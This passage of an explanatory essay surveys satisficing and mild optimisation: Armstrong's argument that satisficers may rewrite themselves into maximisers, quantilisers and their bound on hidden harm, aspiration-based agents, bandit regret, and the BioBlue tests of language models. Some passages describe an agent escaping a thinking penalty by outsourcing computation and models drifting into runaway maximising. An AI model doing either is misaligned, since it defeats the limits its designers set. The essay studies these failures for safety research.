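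Another commenter, BruceyB, gave an example in which rewriting is the only acceptable action. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, she gets 10. Sally knows she would accept the 9, so her expected value is 8.5, which is below her target. If she turned herself into a maximiser before the toss, she would refuse the 9 and get 10, so her expected value would be exactly 9.

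The problem arises because Sally applies her target to one decision at a time. If she applied it to whole policies, she could adopt the policy of refusing the 9 without rewriting anything. She would then act as a maximiser would in this game, but only because her target is so high. With a target of 8.5, accepting the 9 would also be good enough. The case therefore shows that a satisficer may have to act like a maximiser when its target is close to the best it can get, which is much weaker than Armstrong's general conclusion.

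### Costs, caps and undefined behaviour

Rewriting a program as a maximiser takes effort, and so does the search the maximiser then has to do. If pressing a button is enough to reach the target, an optimiser that prefers easy routes is more likely to press the button.

*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* (Kinniment, 2022) describes how a maximiser might come to behave like a satisficer. An embedded agent's thinking is a physical process in the world it acts on, so a designer can make the agent lose utility as it computes. In the paper's example, a machine sells tickets with random numbers between 0 and 1 and pays out on the player's best ticket. If tickets cost something, this is the same problem as the search with a cost per look, and the player should stop once a ticket reaches the reservation value. An agent that loses utility for each plan it considers should likewise stop at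 one that is good enough.

The weak point is the penalty on thinking, which an agent could escape by getting another computer to do the thinking. The agent would often rate this as an excellent plan. Kinniment hoped that the penalty itself would make escape less likely. If thinking is heavily penalised and many ordinary plans are good enough, the agent will probably settle on one of those before it finds an escape. But once it has escaped, nothing restrains it. If the probability of escape were 1 percent at each step, the chance that the agent had escaped would reach 63 percent within a hundred steps and 99 percent within five hundred. Kinniment presented the idea as a research direction and doubted that a simple version would keep an actual agent mild.

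Some critics objected that Armstrong's satisficer was a badly specified maximiser. They argued that if an agent is satisfied with 9 paperclips, its utility function should be flat above 9, and that such an agent already maximises something and gains nothing from conversion. Armstrong replied that they agreed on the facts but defined "satisficer" differently. He used the word for agents that tend to become maximisers, while his critics used it for agents that already are.

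The word covers two different agents. One wants the expected number of paperclips to reach 9. The other counts at most 9 paperclips in any outcome and maximises the expected count. A 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips satisfies the first agent, because the expected number is 10. The second agent considers the gamble almost worthless and would much rather have 9 paperclips for certain. Capping outcomes therefore protects against reckless gambles in a way that setting a target for the expected value doesn't, but it also brings back the obsessive counting.

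In March 2015 Armstrong revised his diagnosis: he now thought the real problem with satisficers is that their behaviour is undefined. He imagined one that needs an expected value of only 0.5 and can make a paperclip by pressing a button. It might just press the button, but it might also turn itself into a maximiser that presses the button, or send out another agent to turn the universe into cream cheese and then press the button. All of these meet the target. People expect a satisficer to do the minimum required, but the target doesn't define "minimum", so designers have to add a definition.

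This is a better account than the one from 2011 because it doesn't rely on the preference for easy routes. It also applies to any agent that has only a threshold, whether or not it can rewrite itself. *Mild optimization* describes satisficing as reflectively consistent, because a satisficer is willing to build another satisficer, but not reflectively stable, because it may be equally willing to build a maximiser.

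An upper limit removes some of this freedom. A commenter on Armstrong's first post suggested an agent that gets a payoff of 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. In 2017, Armstrong described a similar agent, bounded above and below, which has no reason to become a maximiser. Suppose the agent choosing among the four policies in the table must get an expected value between 60 and 70. It can choose A, B or C, but not D, which has an expected value of 80. If it became a maximiser, it would choose D and exceed its upper limit.

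The upper limit applies only to the quantity that the agent measures. The agent with the button could still produce its single paperclip and flood the universe with cream cheese, because the limit doesn't cover cream cheese. To limit harms that nobody has thought to measure, a designer has to restrict how the agent chooses as well as what it achieves.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such a restriction in 2015. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her design, the quantiliser, as a response to utility functions that leave out something the system's operators care about. For instance, a program that maximises its stock market winnings may do so even if it causes a crash.

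A quantiliser starts from a base distribution, which is a list of policies with a probability for each. The base might be the things a competent person would do in the same situation. As *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) defines it, the agent ranks these policies by expected value and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. If q is 1, the agent imitates the base, and as q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser over the policies in the base.

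If the base distribution in the 0-to-100 example is uniform, an agent with q equal to one tenth picks at random among the policies worth 90 to 100 and gets 95 on average. This is 5 points less than a strong optimiser would get, but in exchange the designer gets a bound on hidden harm.

The bound is easy to derive. Let b(p) be the probability of policy p in the base distribution and Q(p) its probability under the quantiliser. The quantiliser drops all policies outside the top fraction q and divides the probabilities of the rest by q so that they add up to 1. No policy therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was:

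Q(p) ≤ b(p)/q

Now let c(p) be a cost that the agent's measure of value leaves out. It can be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(p) and adding up over all policies gives

expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under b

If q is one tenth, the hidden cost is at most ten times what it would be if the agent drew a policy directly from the base distribution. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the cost is or which policies cause it.

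No rule with the same guarantee does better than a quantiliser by the agent's measure. To keep the bound for all possible costs, a rule must not make any policy more than 1/q times as likely as in the base, because a cost that fell only on that policy would then break the bound. The best rule within this limit gives the top-ranked policies as much probability as the limit allows, as a quantiliser does.

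How small q should be depends on how dangerous the base is. Suppose a policy drawn from the base has an expected hidden cost of half a point.

| q | Average measured value | Highest possible expected hidden cost | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 1 | 74 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 500 | about −400 |

One tenth is the best choice here. Going from one tenth to one hundredth adds at most 4.5 points of measured value and could add 45 points of hidden harm. The added harm may well be lower, because the table is based on the assumption that the harmful policies all rank near the top.

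A quantiliser's guaranteed average value is 100 − 50q − k/q, where k is the expected hidden harm of a draw from the base. An agent that searches for a policy worth at least 100(1 − q), and loses k points for each policy it examines, has the same average net value. This is because an agent that draws policies at random from the base and stops at the first one worth 90 or more needs ten draws on average, and its final choice is spread evenly from 90 to 100, which makes it a quantiliser with q equal to one tenth. So the simplest kind of satisficing has a bound on hidden harm, as long as the options arrive at random from a mostly harmless source. An agent that designs its own options, or moves from each option to a better one, has no such bound.

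A quantiliser is also unlikely to turn itself into a maximiser. If one in a million policies in its base distribution involves building a maximiser, a quantiliser with q set to one tenth will build one with a probability of at most one in 100,000. There is no similar limit on this probability for a satisficer defined only by its threshold.

A quantiliser's safety depends on its base distribution. If the base is dangerous, the quantiliser may be up to 1/q times as dangerous as the base. Even ordinary human behaviour could be a poor base if its large expected harms are offset by equally large benefits, because the quantiliser may keep the harms and lose the benefits.

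The guarantee is also of little use when good policies are rare. If only one base policy in a million solves the problem, the agent needs a q of about one in a million to find it reliably, and the bound then allows about a million times the base's expected harm. *Mild optimization* raises a related long-run worry that a quantiliser will tend to fall short of very good futures if they are improbable under the base.

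Repeated choices can weaken the bound even when each choice is harmless by itself. Suppose the agent makes twenty yes-or-no choices, the base picks each answer with probability one half, and the agent applies a q of one half to every choice separately, so it always takes the answer it ranks higher. Each answer is only twice as likely as in the base, but the whole sequence is about a million times as likely. If that sequence spells out a harmful computer program, the agent is about a million times as likely as the base to write it. Ranking whole sequences and applying q once would avoid this, but the number of sequences doubles with every choice.

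*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a newer argument for staying near a base distribution. In its model, a designer can pass on only a limited amount of information about what is valuable, so the agent has to work with a proxy. Unless that amount is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy causes a catastrophe and does worse than an uninformed policy that keeps things at their present level. But an agent constrained to stay close enough to the base distribution can improve on the present level even with a modest amount of information. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law". The law establishes that a useful amount of optimisation exists, but finding that amount is a separate problem. A designer who doesn't know how harmful the base distribution is has the same difficulty in choosing q.

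### Aiming at a target value

Aspiration-based designs build on the idea of an upper limit. The user gives the agent a target to hit on average, rather than asking for as much value as possible or for at least some amount. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024), the target can be a range and cover several quantities at once. One of the paper's examples is to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The agent never combines the quantities into a single score, so the user doesn't have to decide how many oranges a euro is worth.

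A target alone doesn't make an agent mild. In the 0-to-100 example, an agent could average 60 by taking the best policy with probability 0.6 and the worst with probability 0.4, which would combine the dangers of maximising and minimising.

The agent of Dima and colleagues avoids such extremes by choosing an action fairly freely and then correcting for it. Suppose its target is 60 and it picks an action worth 80. It then looks for an action below the target, say one worth 50, and takes the first with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3, which averages 60. The algorithm makes the probability of the freely chosen action as large as it can.

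When a task has several steps, the agent also has to update its target after each one. If it does this by subtracting what it has already earned, it can miss the target. Suppose the target is an average total of 60, the first action earns either 20 or 80 with equal probability, and the final step can earn anything from 0 to 40. After earning 20, the agent aims for another 40 and finishes with 60. After earning 80, it would have to earn −20, which is impossible, so the closest it can get is to earn nothing and finish with 80. Its average total is therefore 70, which is 10 above the target.

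Dima and colleagues prevent this by first working backwards from the end of the task to find the lowest and highest averages that the agent can still reach from every state. In the example, the lowest average total after the first action is 50 and the highest is 90, so a target of 60 lies a quarter of the way up. The agent then aims for the point a quarter of the way up the remaining range, and that point is 10 in both cases. It finishes with either 30 or 90, which gives the required average of 60. Because each new target is still feasible, the agent can always find an action to meet it.

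The guarantee covers only the average. The agent that subtracted its earnings missed the target on average, but both of its possible totals were closer to 60. A better plan is to aim for 20 after a poor first step and 0 after a good one, which gives totals of 40 and 80 and still averages 60. Dima and colleagues suggest that when several actions meet the target, the agent could also consider which of them reduces variation in the total.

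They propose safety criteria for the same purpose. The agent could prefer actions that resemble a default policy learned from people, or avoid states from which it could cause disorder in its surroundings. They advise against maximising or minimising any of these criteria, since that would bring back the problem they are trying to avoid. Instead, they suggest that the agent choose at random, with only a bias towards actions that score well, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. Quantilisers rest on the same reasoning, and both approaches fail if many of the available actions are harmful.

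In this framework, a satisficer is an agent whose target range runs from some minimum up to the best possible value. As the task goes on, the algorithm may shrink the range so that its top falls below the best possible value, and the agent then avoids maximising where an ordinary satisficer might maximise. A range can also apply to probabilities. For example, a user could ask for at least a 0.95 probability of getting a pink car, so that the agent has no reason to raise the probability from 0.999 to 0.9999.

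Dima and colleagues proved that their algorithm meets any feasible target if the agent has a correct model of a finite world in which no state recurs. They also reported promising early results for a single quantity when the agent has to learn about its world by trial and error. Learning makes the method more fragile, because an agent that misjudges the lowest or highest value it can still reach will pass on the wrong target. They have not shown that the safety criteria prevent harm in a realistic task.

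### Whether language models keep to a bounded target

Designers can give a language model a bounded target in plain words, which is much simpler than any of these algorithms. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tests whether models keep to such targets over many steps. In the simplest test, the model has to keep a number close to a target, as an animal keeps its body temperature steady. At each step the number changes by a random amount between −5 and +3, and the model can add any amount to it but can't subtract. The model earns a point for each unit it adds. If the number is more than 10 away from the target, the model loses ten points for each unit of that distance.

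On average the number falls by 1 per step, so the model needs to add only about 1 per step to keep it steady. If the model overshoots, it can only wait for the number to drift down again. An overshoot of 50 will put the number outside the permitted range for about forty steps.

A second test has two such numbers. In a third, the model harvests a resource that grows back faster when more of it is left. Under the paper's formula, a model that starts with the full stock of 20 units can harvest 5 units per step indefinitely, while one that takes everything at once gets only 1 unit per step from then on. In the last test, the model has to divide its effort between two goals, each with diminishing returns.

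Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran each test ten times for a hundred steps with two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. The models received the rules, their full history and a separate score for each objective. Some runs went well throughout. In many others the model behaved sensibly for tens of steps and then went wrong in a recognisable way, such as adding larger and larger amounts, pursuing one objective while neglecting the other, or falling into a repetitive pattern the task didn't call for. The models still had plenty of room in their context windows, which hold the text they can take into account, so a lack of space doesn't explain these failures.

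In an earlier summary, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta present the work as a check on whether the old worry about runaway maximisers applies to language models. A model that drove one quantity up without limit looked like a maximiser but lost points, because the tests contain no loophole that rewards excess. Both a strong optimiser of the stated scores and a competent satisficer would have kept to the target.

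Pihlakas and Kuriakose mention a simpler explanation, that the models tend to copy their own earlier answers. A model that has raised its amount a few times in a row may continue the series whatever the scores are. Their tests can't show whether this happened or the models had in effect changed objectives. A further test could hide the earlier answers and show only the current state, which Pihlakas and Kuriakose say is enough to do the task well. If the runaway behaviour stopped, copying would be the likelier cause.

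The evidence is also limited, because the researchers identified the failures partly by reading the records themselves, and ten runs per model are too few to estimate how often each failure happens. Both models date from 2024 and have since been replaced by far more capable ones, so the results don't show how often current models fail. The results are still relevant to testing current models, because many of the failed runs began with tens of good steps, and a test of only twenty steps would have missed those failures.

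## Why an ideal learner can settle for the worse policy

In most of the searches described so far, the agent learned a policy's value from one look. When results vary from one use to the next, an agent has to use a policy many times to learn its value. A new drug may fail with its first patient and still be better than the old one. Each time the agent tests a worse policy, it also gives up a chance to use the better one.

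Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine known as a one-armed bandit. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015) describes an agent that chooses among several options, called arms, each with an unknown average reward. At each step it uses one option and sees only that option's reward. It has to balance exploring the options against using the one that looks best so far.

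### Giving up after one failure

Suppose an agent knows from long use that its policy succeeds 60 percent of the time. It has never tried a second policy, whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. The agent has a discount factor of 0.9, so a success on the next trial is worth 0.9 of a success now. Using the known policy forever is worth 0.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), or 6 immediate successes.

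The untried policy has an expected success rate of only 0.5, but the agent should still try it. By Bayes' rule, a success would raise the expected rate to two thirds and a failure would lower it to one third. If the agent keeps the new policy after a success and returns to the old one after a failure, its plan is worth

0.5 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 6.67 + 0.5 × 6) = 6.2

An agent that stays ready to drop the new policy later, if it starts to fail, gets about 6.4.

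If the first trial fails, a second one has a one-in-three chance of success, and a success would only bring the expected rate back to 0.5. Trying again would be worth about 5.8 in total, less than the 6 from the known policy, so the agent returns to the known policy.

In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins showed that an agent can make such comparisons with a single number for each policy, much as Weitzman's searcher does with reservation values. The Gittins index of an uncertain policy is the success rate a known policy would need to be an equally good first choice. The agent always uses the policy with the highest index. For a discount factor of 0.9, *Multi-armed Bandit Allocation Indices* (2011), by Gittins, Glazebrook and Weber, lists an index of 0.703 for the untried policy and 0.500 after one failure. The known policy's success rate of 0.6 lies between the two, so the agent tries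 the new policy and drops it if the first trial fails.

Once the agent stops trying the new policy, it never returns to it, because using the old policy gives it no information about the new one and its reason for stopping still holds. But the new policy may have been better. In 8 percent of all cases, the new policy's success rate p is above 0.6 and its first trial fails (the integral of 1 − p from 0.6 to 1 is 0.08). The agent then gives up a policy that is better by 13 percentage points on average. It can also give up a better policy later. One success followed by two failures lowers the index to 0.52, which brings the total to about 9.5 percent, and longer unlucky sequences add a little more.

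A more patient agent makes this mistake less often. With a discount factor of 0.99, the index is 0.70 after one failure and 0.57 after two, so the agent gives up only after two failures at the start. It abandons a better policy this way in about 2 percent of cases. But for any discount factor below 1, enough failures will make the agent give up.

The agent is ideal in that no plan has a higher expected value than its own, given its beliefs. Those beliefs could still be badly wrong. If the agent were wrongly certain that the new policy succeeded at most 60 percent of the time, it would never try that policy and so would never discover the error.

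### Incomplete learning in markets

The economist Michael Rothschild concluded in *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (1974) that an ideal learner can settle for the worse policy, which economists call incomplete learning. In his model, a store can charge either of two prices and doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at each. If the store maximises expected discounted profit, it will almost certainly end up charging only one price, and there is a positive probability that this is the less profitable one. Two stores with the same kind of customers and the same initial beliefs can therefore charge different prices forever, just because their first few customers behaved differently.

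McLennan showed in 1984 that learning can be incomplete even when a seller can choose any price and so can test a slightly different one at little cost. This happens because some prices are uninformative. Suppose the probability that a customer buys at price x is either 1.25 − 0.015x or 0.75 − 0.005x, and the seller considers the two equally likely. If he cares only about the next customer, his best price is 50. But half the customers buy at 50 in either case, so he learns nothing from his sales and charges 50 again. He earns an average of 25 per customer, but could earn about 26 by charging 42 in the first case or about 28 by charging 75 in the second.

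A seller who looks further ahead has more reason to experiment, and in this example he might well try another price. McLennan showed that even such a seller may end up at an uninformative price. In 2000, Brezzi and Lai extended the analysis to problems with many options and more general reward distributions, and again found that an agent with a discount factor below 1 can settle on an inferior option.

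### The hot stove effect

Most learners don't calculate a Gittins index, and simpler rules can fail far more often. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), Denrell and March named one such failure the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. A learner who underestimates a policy stops using it and gets no further results that could correct the estimate. Overestimates do get corrected, because the learner keeps using the policy, so the errors that last are mostly underestimates.

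Suppose one policy always yields 50 and another yields 80 with probability 0.6 and 20 otherwise. The second is worth 56 on average. A learner tries it and keeps using it as long as its average so far is at least 50, which is the case until the bad results outnumber the good ones. Let h be the probability that this ever happens. The first result is bad with probability 0.4, which ends the trial. If it is good, bad results have to overcome a lead of one and then move one further ahead, and each of these steps also has probability h. So

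h = 0.4 + 0.6h²

and the relevant solution is h = 2/3. Two thirds of such learners end up with the worse policy for good. If good and bad results were equally likely, both policies would be worth 50, yet every learner would eventually abandon the risky one. An observer might conclude that they all dislike risk, although nothing in their rule penalises it.

The problem disappears if learners also see the reward they would have received from the policy they rejected. In *The Limits of Learning* (2018), Rich and Gureckis compared people with and without this kind of information to study what they call learning traps, false beliefs that survive long experience. Participants decided whether to approach or avoid cartoon bees, which were friendly or dangerous depending on a combination of two features. Participants who learned about a bee only when they approached it often settled on a one-feature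 rule and so avoided many friendly bees. Those who received feedback on every bee were more likely to learn the correct rule.

People can easily settle on the simpler rule. Someone stung by a bee with double wings and stripes may decide that double wings mean danger. Avoiding all double-winged bees prevents further stings, which seems to confirm the rule, but it also keeps the person from learning that double-winged bees without stripes are harmless. If all combinations are equally common, this person avoids a third of the friendly bees. Rich and Gureckis tried several changes meant to help people out of this trap, but many still fell into it.

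### Learning to meet a threshold

An agent that doesn't discount the future and wants the highest total over many steps has to keep checking the policies that look worse. Researchers measure its losses by regret, the total difference between what the best policy would have earned on average and what the agent's choices earned on average. Reverdy and colleagues describe Lai and Robbins's 1985 proof that an agent that solves the problem in general must use each inferior policy a number of times that grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Its regret therefore never stops growing, though it grows more and more slowly. If two policies differ by 10 points and their results have a standard deviation of 20, the agent must use the worse one roughly 55 times in a thousand steps and 110 times in a million.

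An agent that only wants to reach an aspiration level S can do better by its own standard. Its satisficing regret after T steps is

max(S − m₁, 0) + max(S − m₂, 0) + … + max(S − m_T, 0)

where m₁ is the average value of the policy it uses at the first step, and so on. If S is 60, each use of a policy worth 40 adds 20 points, while policies worth 65 and 100 add nothing. Using the policy worth 100 doesn't make up for having used the one worth 40.

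Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, analyse a very simple algorithm for this goal. The agent uses every policy once. After that, if any policy has an average of at least S so far, it uses the one with the highest average, and otherwise it picks at random. If the best policy is truly worth more than S, the expected satisficing regret stays below a fixed limit however long the agent continues. For payoffs between 0 and 1, each policy below S contributes at most

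d + 2/d + 2d/g²

to the limit, where d is the amount by which that policy falls short of S and g the amount by which the best policy exceeds it. With success rates of 0.4 and 0.8 and an S of 0.6, the limit is about 20, which corresponds to a hundred uses of the worse policy. If the better policy succeeded only 65 percent of the time, the limit would be about 170.

Regret can stop growing because the agent compares each policy with a fixed value, S. Once a good policy's average has settled above S, the agent doesn't need to know how good the others are. It may therefore use a policy worth 65 forever even if one worth 100 is available. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers only shortfalls below S.

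The agent still has to monitor the policy it uses. If it tested the policies for a while and then committed to one permanently, with a 1 percent chance that the chosen policy was below S, its expected satisficing regret would grow in proportion to the number of steps. Reverdy and colleagues make the related point that an agent that insists on being certain its policy is good enough will explore forever, because no finite number of trials can make it certain. An agent that accepts a small doubt will settle after a finite time.

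In a later version of their work, from 2017, Reverdy and colleagues claimed that satisficing regret must also grow logarithmically. Michel and colleagues found that the proof mistakenly relied on a theorem about an agent that has to find all the policies above the threshold, whereas a satisficing agent needs only one.

The simple algorithm fails if no policy reaches S, because the agent keeps picking at random. Sat-UCB, a second algorithm from Michel and colleagues, handles this case by giving each policy an optimistic estimate, which is its average plus a margin that is larger for policies with fewer trials. If no average reaches S, the agent picks among the policies whose optimistic estimates reach S. If no optimistic estimate reaches S either, it uses the policy with the highest one, as a standard learning algorithm would. Sat-UCB's satisficing regret stays bounded if the best policy exceeds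 S, and its ordinary regret grows only logarithmically if no policy reaches S.

An agent using Sat-UCB with an S of 0.7 wouldn't give up the untried policy in the earlier example after one failure. The known policy's average of 60 percent is below S, and the agent's optimistic estimate of the other policy would still be high. With an S of 0.55 and a well-established record for the known policy, the agent would return to the known policy after that failure, because only that policy's average would reach S.

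In *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018) use a single formula for both exploring and settling. The agent subtracts the aspiration level from each policy's average reward, multiplies the result by the number of times it has used the policy, and takes the policy with the highest score. Suppose one policy has averaged 0.4 over seven trials and another 0.6 over two. With an aspiration level of 0.7, the scores are −2.1 and −0.2, so the agent takes the less-tried second policy. With a level of 0.3, the scores are 0.7 and 0.6, so it takes the first. When both averages exceed the aspiration level, the agent can therefore prefer a policy it has used more often to one with a higher average.

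Tamatsukuri and Takahashi prove that this agent eventually uses only policies above its level, if there are any. They also argue that its ordinary regret stays finite when the level is midway between the best and second-best policies, since only the best policy is then good enough. They acknowledge in a footnote that this second proof relies on approximations, though their simulations support it. The agent also needs to know where to put the level, which an ordinary learner doesn't know.

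### When there are too many policies to test

An agent that can set a price or a dose to any value has infinitely many policies, so it can't try each one. Many of them may also lie just below S. Detecting a small shortfall δ takes on the order of 1/δ² trials, so an agent that keeps each policy until the evidence is against it can lose a great deal.

Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, instead require evidence that a policy is good enough before keeping it. Their algorithm, SELECT, works in rounds. Each round first runs an ordinary learning algorithm for a while and picks at random one of the policies it used, which is likely to be fairly good. SELECT then tests that policy for a fixed number of steps and computes a cautious estimate, the average reward minus a margin. It keeps the policy as long as this estimate is at least S, and otherwise starts a new,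 longer round.

This test rejects many good policies at first. In the standard case, the fourth round has 256 test steps and the fifth has 1,024. Suppose S is 0.6 and a policy averages 0.8. After 256 steps the margin is about 0.29, so the cautious estimate is 0.51 and the agent drops the policy. After 1,024 steps the margin is about 0.16, so the estimate is 0.64, which is high enough to pass.

SELECT's expected satisficing regret is bounded if the best policy exceeds S and the ordinary algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps. With K policies the bound is roughly K/g, where g is again the amount by which the best policy exceeds S, and Feng and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. If no policy reaches S, SELECT does about as well as the ordinary algorithm it uses. Even when expected regret is bounded, a rare run can have very large regret,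 so they also designed a variant with slower-growing rounds and wider margins, which makes such runs much less likely.

### Budgets and changing conditions

A policy can be good enough and still use up resources too fast. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2026) extends SELECT to agents with a fixed budget. Such an agent may have to mix options at random. Suppose one option is worth 90 and uses one unit of the resource per step, another is worth 30 and uses nothing, and the budget allows half a unit per step. Choosing each with probability one half then yields 60 on average.

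An agent could also earn this average by using the first option until the budget ran out and then the second. It would have no ordinary regret, but with an aspiration level of 55, it would fall 25 points short at every step in the second half. The new algorithm therefore assigns resources step by step, keeps part of the budget in reserve against bad luck, and takes no action at some steps to limit consumption. Its satisficing regret is again bounded if some mixture that fits the budget exceeds the aspiration level. The result assumes that the budget grows in proportion to the number of steps, and Feng and colleagues tested the algorithm only on simulated pricing problems.

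All these guarantees assume that each policy's value stays the same. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, prove that a single change at an unknown time invalidates them. Even if some policy always exceeds the threshold, the lowest satisficing regret an algorithm can guarantee grows with the product of the number of periods between changes and the logarithm of the number of steps. If the agent knew when the changes happened, it could restart after each one, and its regret would depend only on the number of changes.

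An agent with a good policy has to tell a real decline from a run of bad luck. Over a longer period it will meet more runs of bad luck, so it must demand stronger evidence before it abandons the policy, and after a real decline it loses more while it waits for that evidence. Zhang and colleagues identify a case in which regret still stays bounded, where one policy is always good enough and no good enough policy ever becomes inadequate. A satisficing agent can therefore ignore improvements in other policies, but it can't ignore a decline in its own.

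### Policies that change the agent's situation

In a bandit problem, the agent faces the same choice at every step, whatever it did before. Usually, an agent's actions also affect which situation it meets next. In *Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in MDPs*, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner study this more general case with Markov decision processes, models in which each action yields a reward and moves the agent to a new state with some probability.

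Their algorithm first samples every action in every state to estimate a model of the environment, then computes the best policy in that model. If the policy's estimated average reward reaches the aspiration level, the agent uses it for a while; otherwise it collects more samples. The expected satisficing regret stays bounded if some policy's true average reward exceeds the level. The agent satisfices only in deciding when to explore, since it still optimises within its model. In *From Satisficing to Optimization in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Ortner notes that finding a merely adequate policy could be much faster in a large model, but that the regret guarantees would probably be weaker. He also lists the exact size of the unavoidable regret as an open question, even for bandit problems with more than two options.

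Hajiabolhassan and Ortner assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can always recover from a mistake. Without this assumption, sampling every action in every state could be fatal.

### The danger of exploring forever

A much stricter requirement than meeting a threshold is that an agent's performance approach the best possible in every environment it might be in. The agent's shortfall at each step is the difference between the highest expected future reward it could still achieve from its present situation and the expected future reward under its own policy. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this shortfall goes to zero with probability 1 in every environment in some large class. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average of the shortfalls over all steps so far go to zero. These terms are unrelated to weak and strong optimisers, because both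 compare the agent with the best policy rather than with a threshold.

In a bandit problem, suppose an agent tries an inferior-looking policy at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and otherwise uses the policy with the best average. It explores only 20 times in the first million steps, so its average shortfall goes to zero. But its shortfall whenever it is about to explore doesn't shrink over time, so it is optimal only in the weak sense. If it instead explored at random with probability 1/t at step t, its shortfall at each step would go to zero, and it would be optimal in the strong sense.

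Both agents explore infinitely often, which is necessary when the class of possible environments is large. However long an agent has observed its environment, some environment in the class fits everything it has seen but gives a much higher reward for a course of action it has neglected. If the agent stopped exploring, it would fall short in that environment forever. This is why even AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments, isn't asymptotically optimal. Like the agent that gave up after one failure, it can decide that further exploration isn't worth the lost reward.

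In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2021), Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved that, under an assumption about the true environment, an agent with such a guarantee will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. An agent that has to keep trying everything it can do will eventually try something it can't recover from. If each exploration carries a 1 percent risk of irreversible disaster, the agent has a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred explorations and a 0.004 percent chance of surviving a thousand. If the agent never stops exploring and the risk of each exploration stays the same, exploring less and less often only postpones the disaster.

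An agent that suffers an irreversible disaster can still be asymptotically optimal, because its shortfall is measured against the best it could do from its present situation. After such a disaster no policy does any better, so a destroyed agent has a shortfall of zero.

The result doesn't apply in environments where an agent can always recover, as much of learning theory assumes it can. It also doesn't mean that exploration is usually a mistake, since an agent can still make a limited number of tests that it has reason to think carry little risk. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a person who knows which actions to avoid. The agent hands control to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more by doing so. It is guaranteed only to approach or exceed the mentor's performance, so if the mentor never tries the best policy, the agent may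 never find it.

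## Standards that rise after success and fall after failure

A moving aspiration level is a compromise between exploring forever, which risks disaster, and stopping for good, which may leave the agent with an inferior policy. The agent is satisfied most of the time, but it searches again whenever its aspiration level is higher than what its policy yields.

In a passage that Wall quotes, Simon expected two benefits from a standard that rises after easy searches and falls after hard ones. Some policy would eventually meet the standard as it fell, so the agent wouldn't search forever, and few policies, perhaps only one, would still meet it as it rose. Simon called the principle vague and gave no exact formula, and whether the standard brings both benefits depends on the formula.

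Suppose an agent has a level of 80 and a policy worth 40, and at each step its level moves halfway to the payoff it has just received. The level falls to 60, then 50, then 45, and gets ever closer to 40. The agent searches because of the gap between its level and its payoff. If it ignores gaps of less than 5 points, it stops searching after the fourth step unless it has found something better by then, because its level is already close to 40. If the level moved only a tenth of the way at each step, the agent would have twenty steps to search.

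Raising the level after success never restarts the search by itself. A level of 20 rises to 30, 35 and 37.5 but doesn't pass 40, so an agent whose policy always yields 40 stays satisfied. The higher level matters only if the policy gets worse. Suppose a policy that has long yielded 70 starts to yield 55. An agent whose level has risen to about 70 will now search, while an agent that has always received 55 won't, although both have the same policy and alternatives.

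### Realistic and ambitious satisficers

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996), in *Case-Based Optimization*, worked out what such a formula needs if a satisficer is to end up with the best policy. Their agent faces a bandit problem with a finite number of policies and makes no use of probabilities. It remembers what each policy has paid and gives each one a score,

U = (x₁ − H) + (x₂ − H) + … + (xₙ − H)

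where x₁ to xₙ are the payoffs from the n times it used the policy and H is its current aspiration level. It always uses the policy with the highest score. An untried policy scores 0, so the agent tries something new only when every policy it has tried has a negative score. (Tamatsukuri and Takahashi's learner uses the same score.)

After each step the agent sets its new level to

αH + (1 − α)M

where M is the highest average payoff of any policy so far and α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Gilboa and Schmeidler call an agent with this rule realistic. If α is one half, the level moves halfway to the best average.

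Realism alone can leave the agent with the worse policy. Suppose one policy always pays 40 and another always pays 70, α is one half, and the level starts at 20. If the agent starts with the policy that pays 40, its level rises to 30 and the policy scores 10. The level then approaches 40 from below, so the score stays positive and the agent never tries the policy that pays 70.

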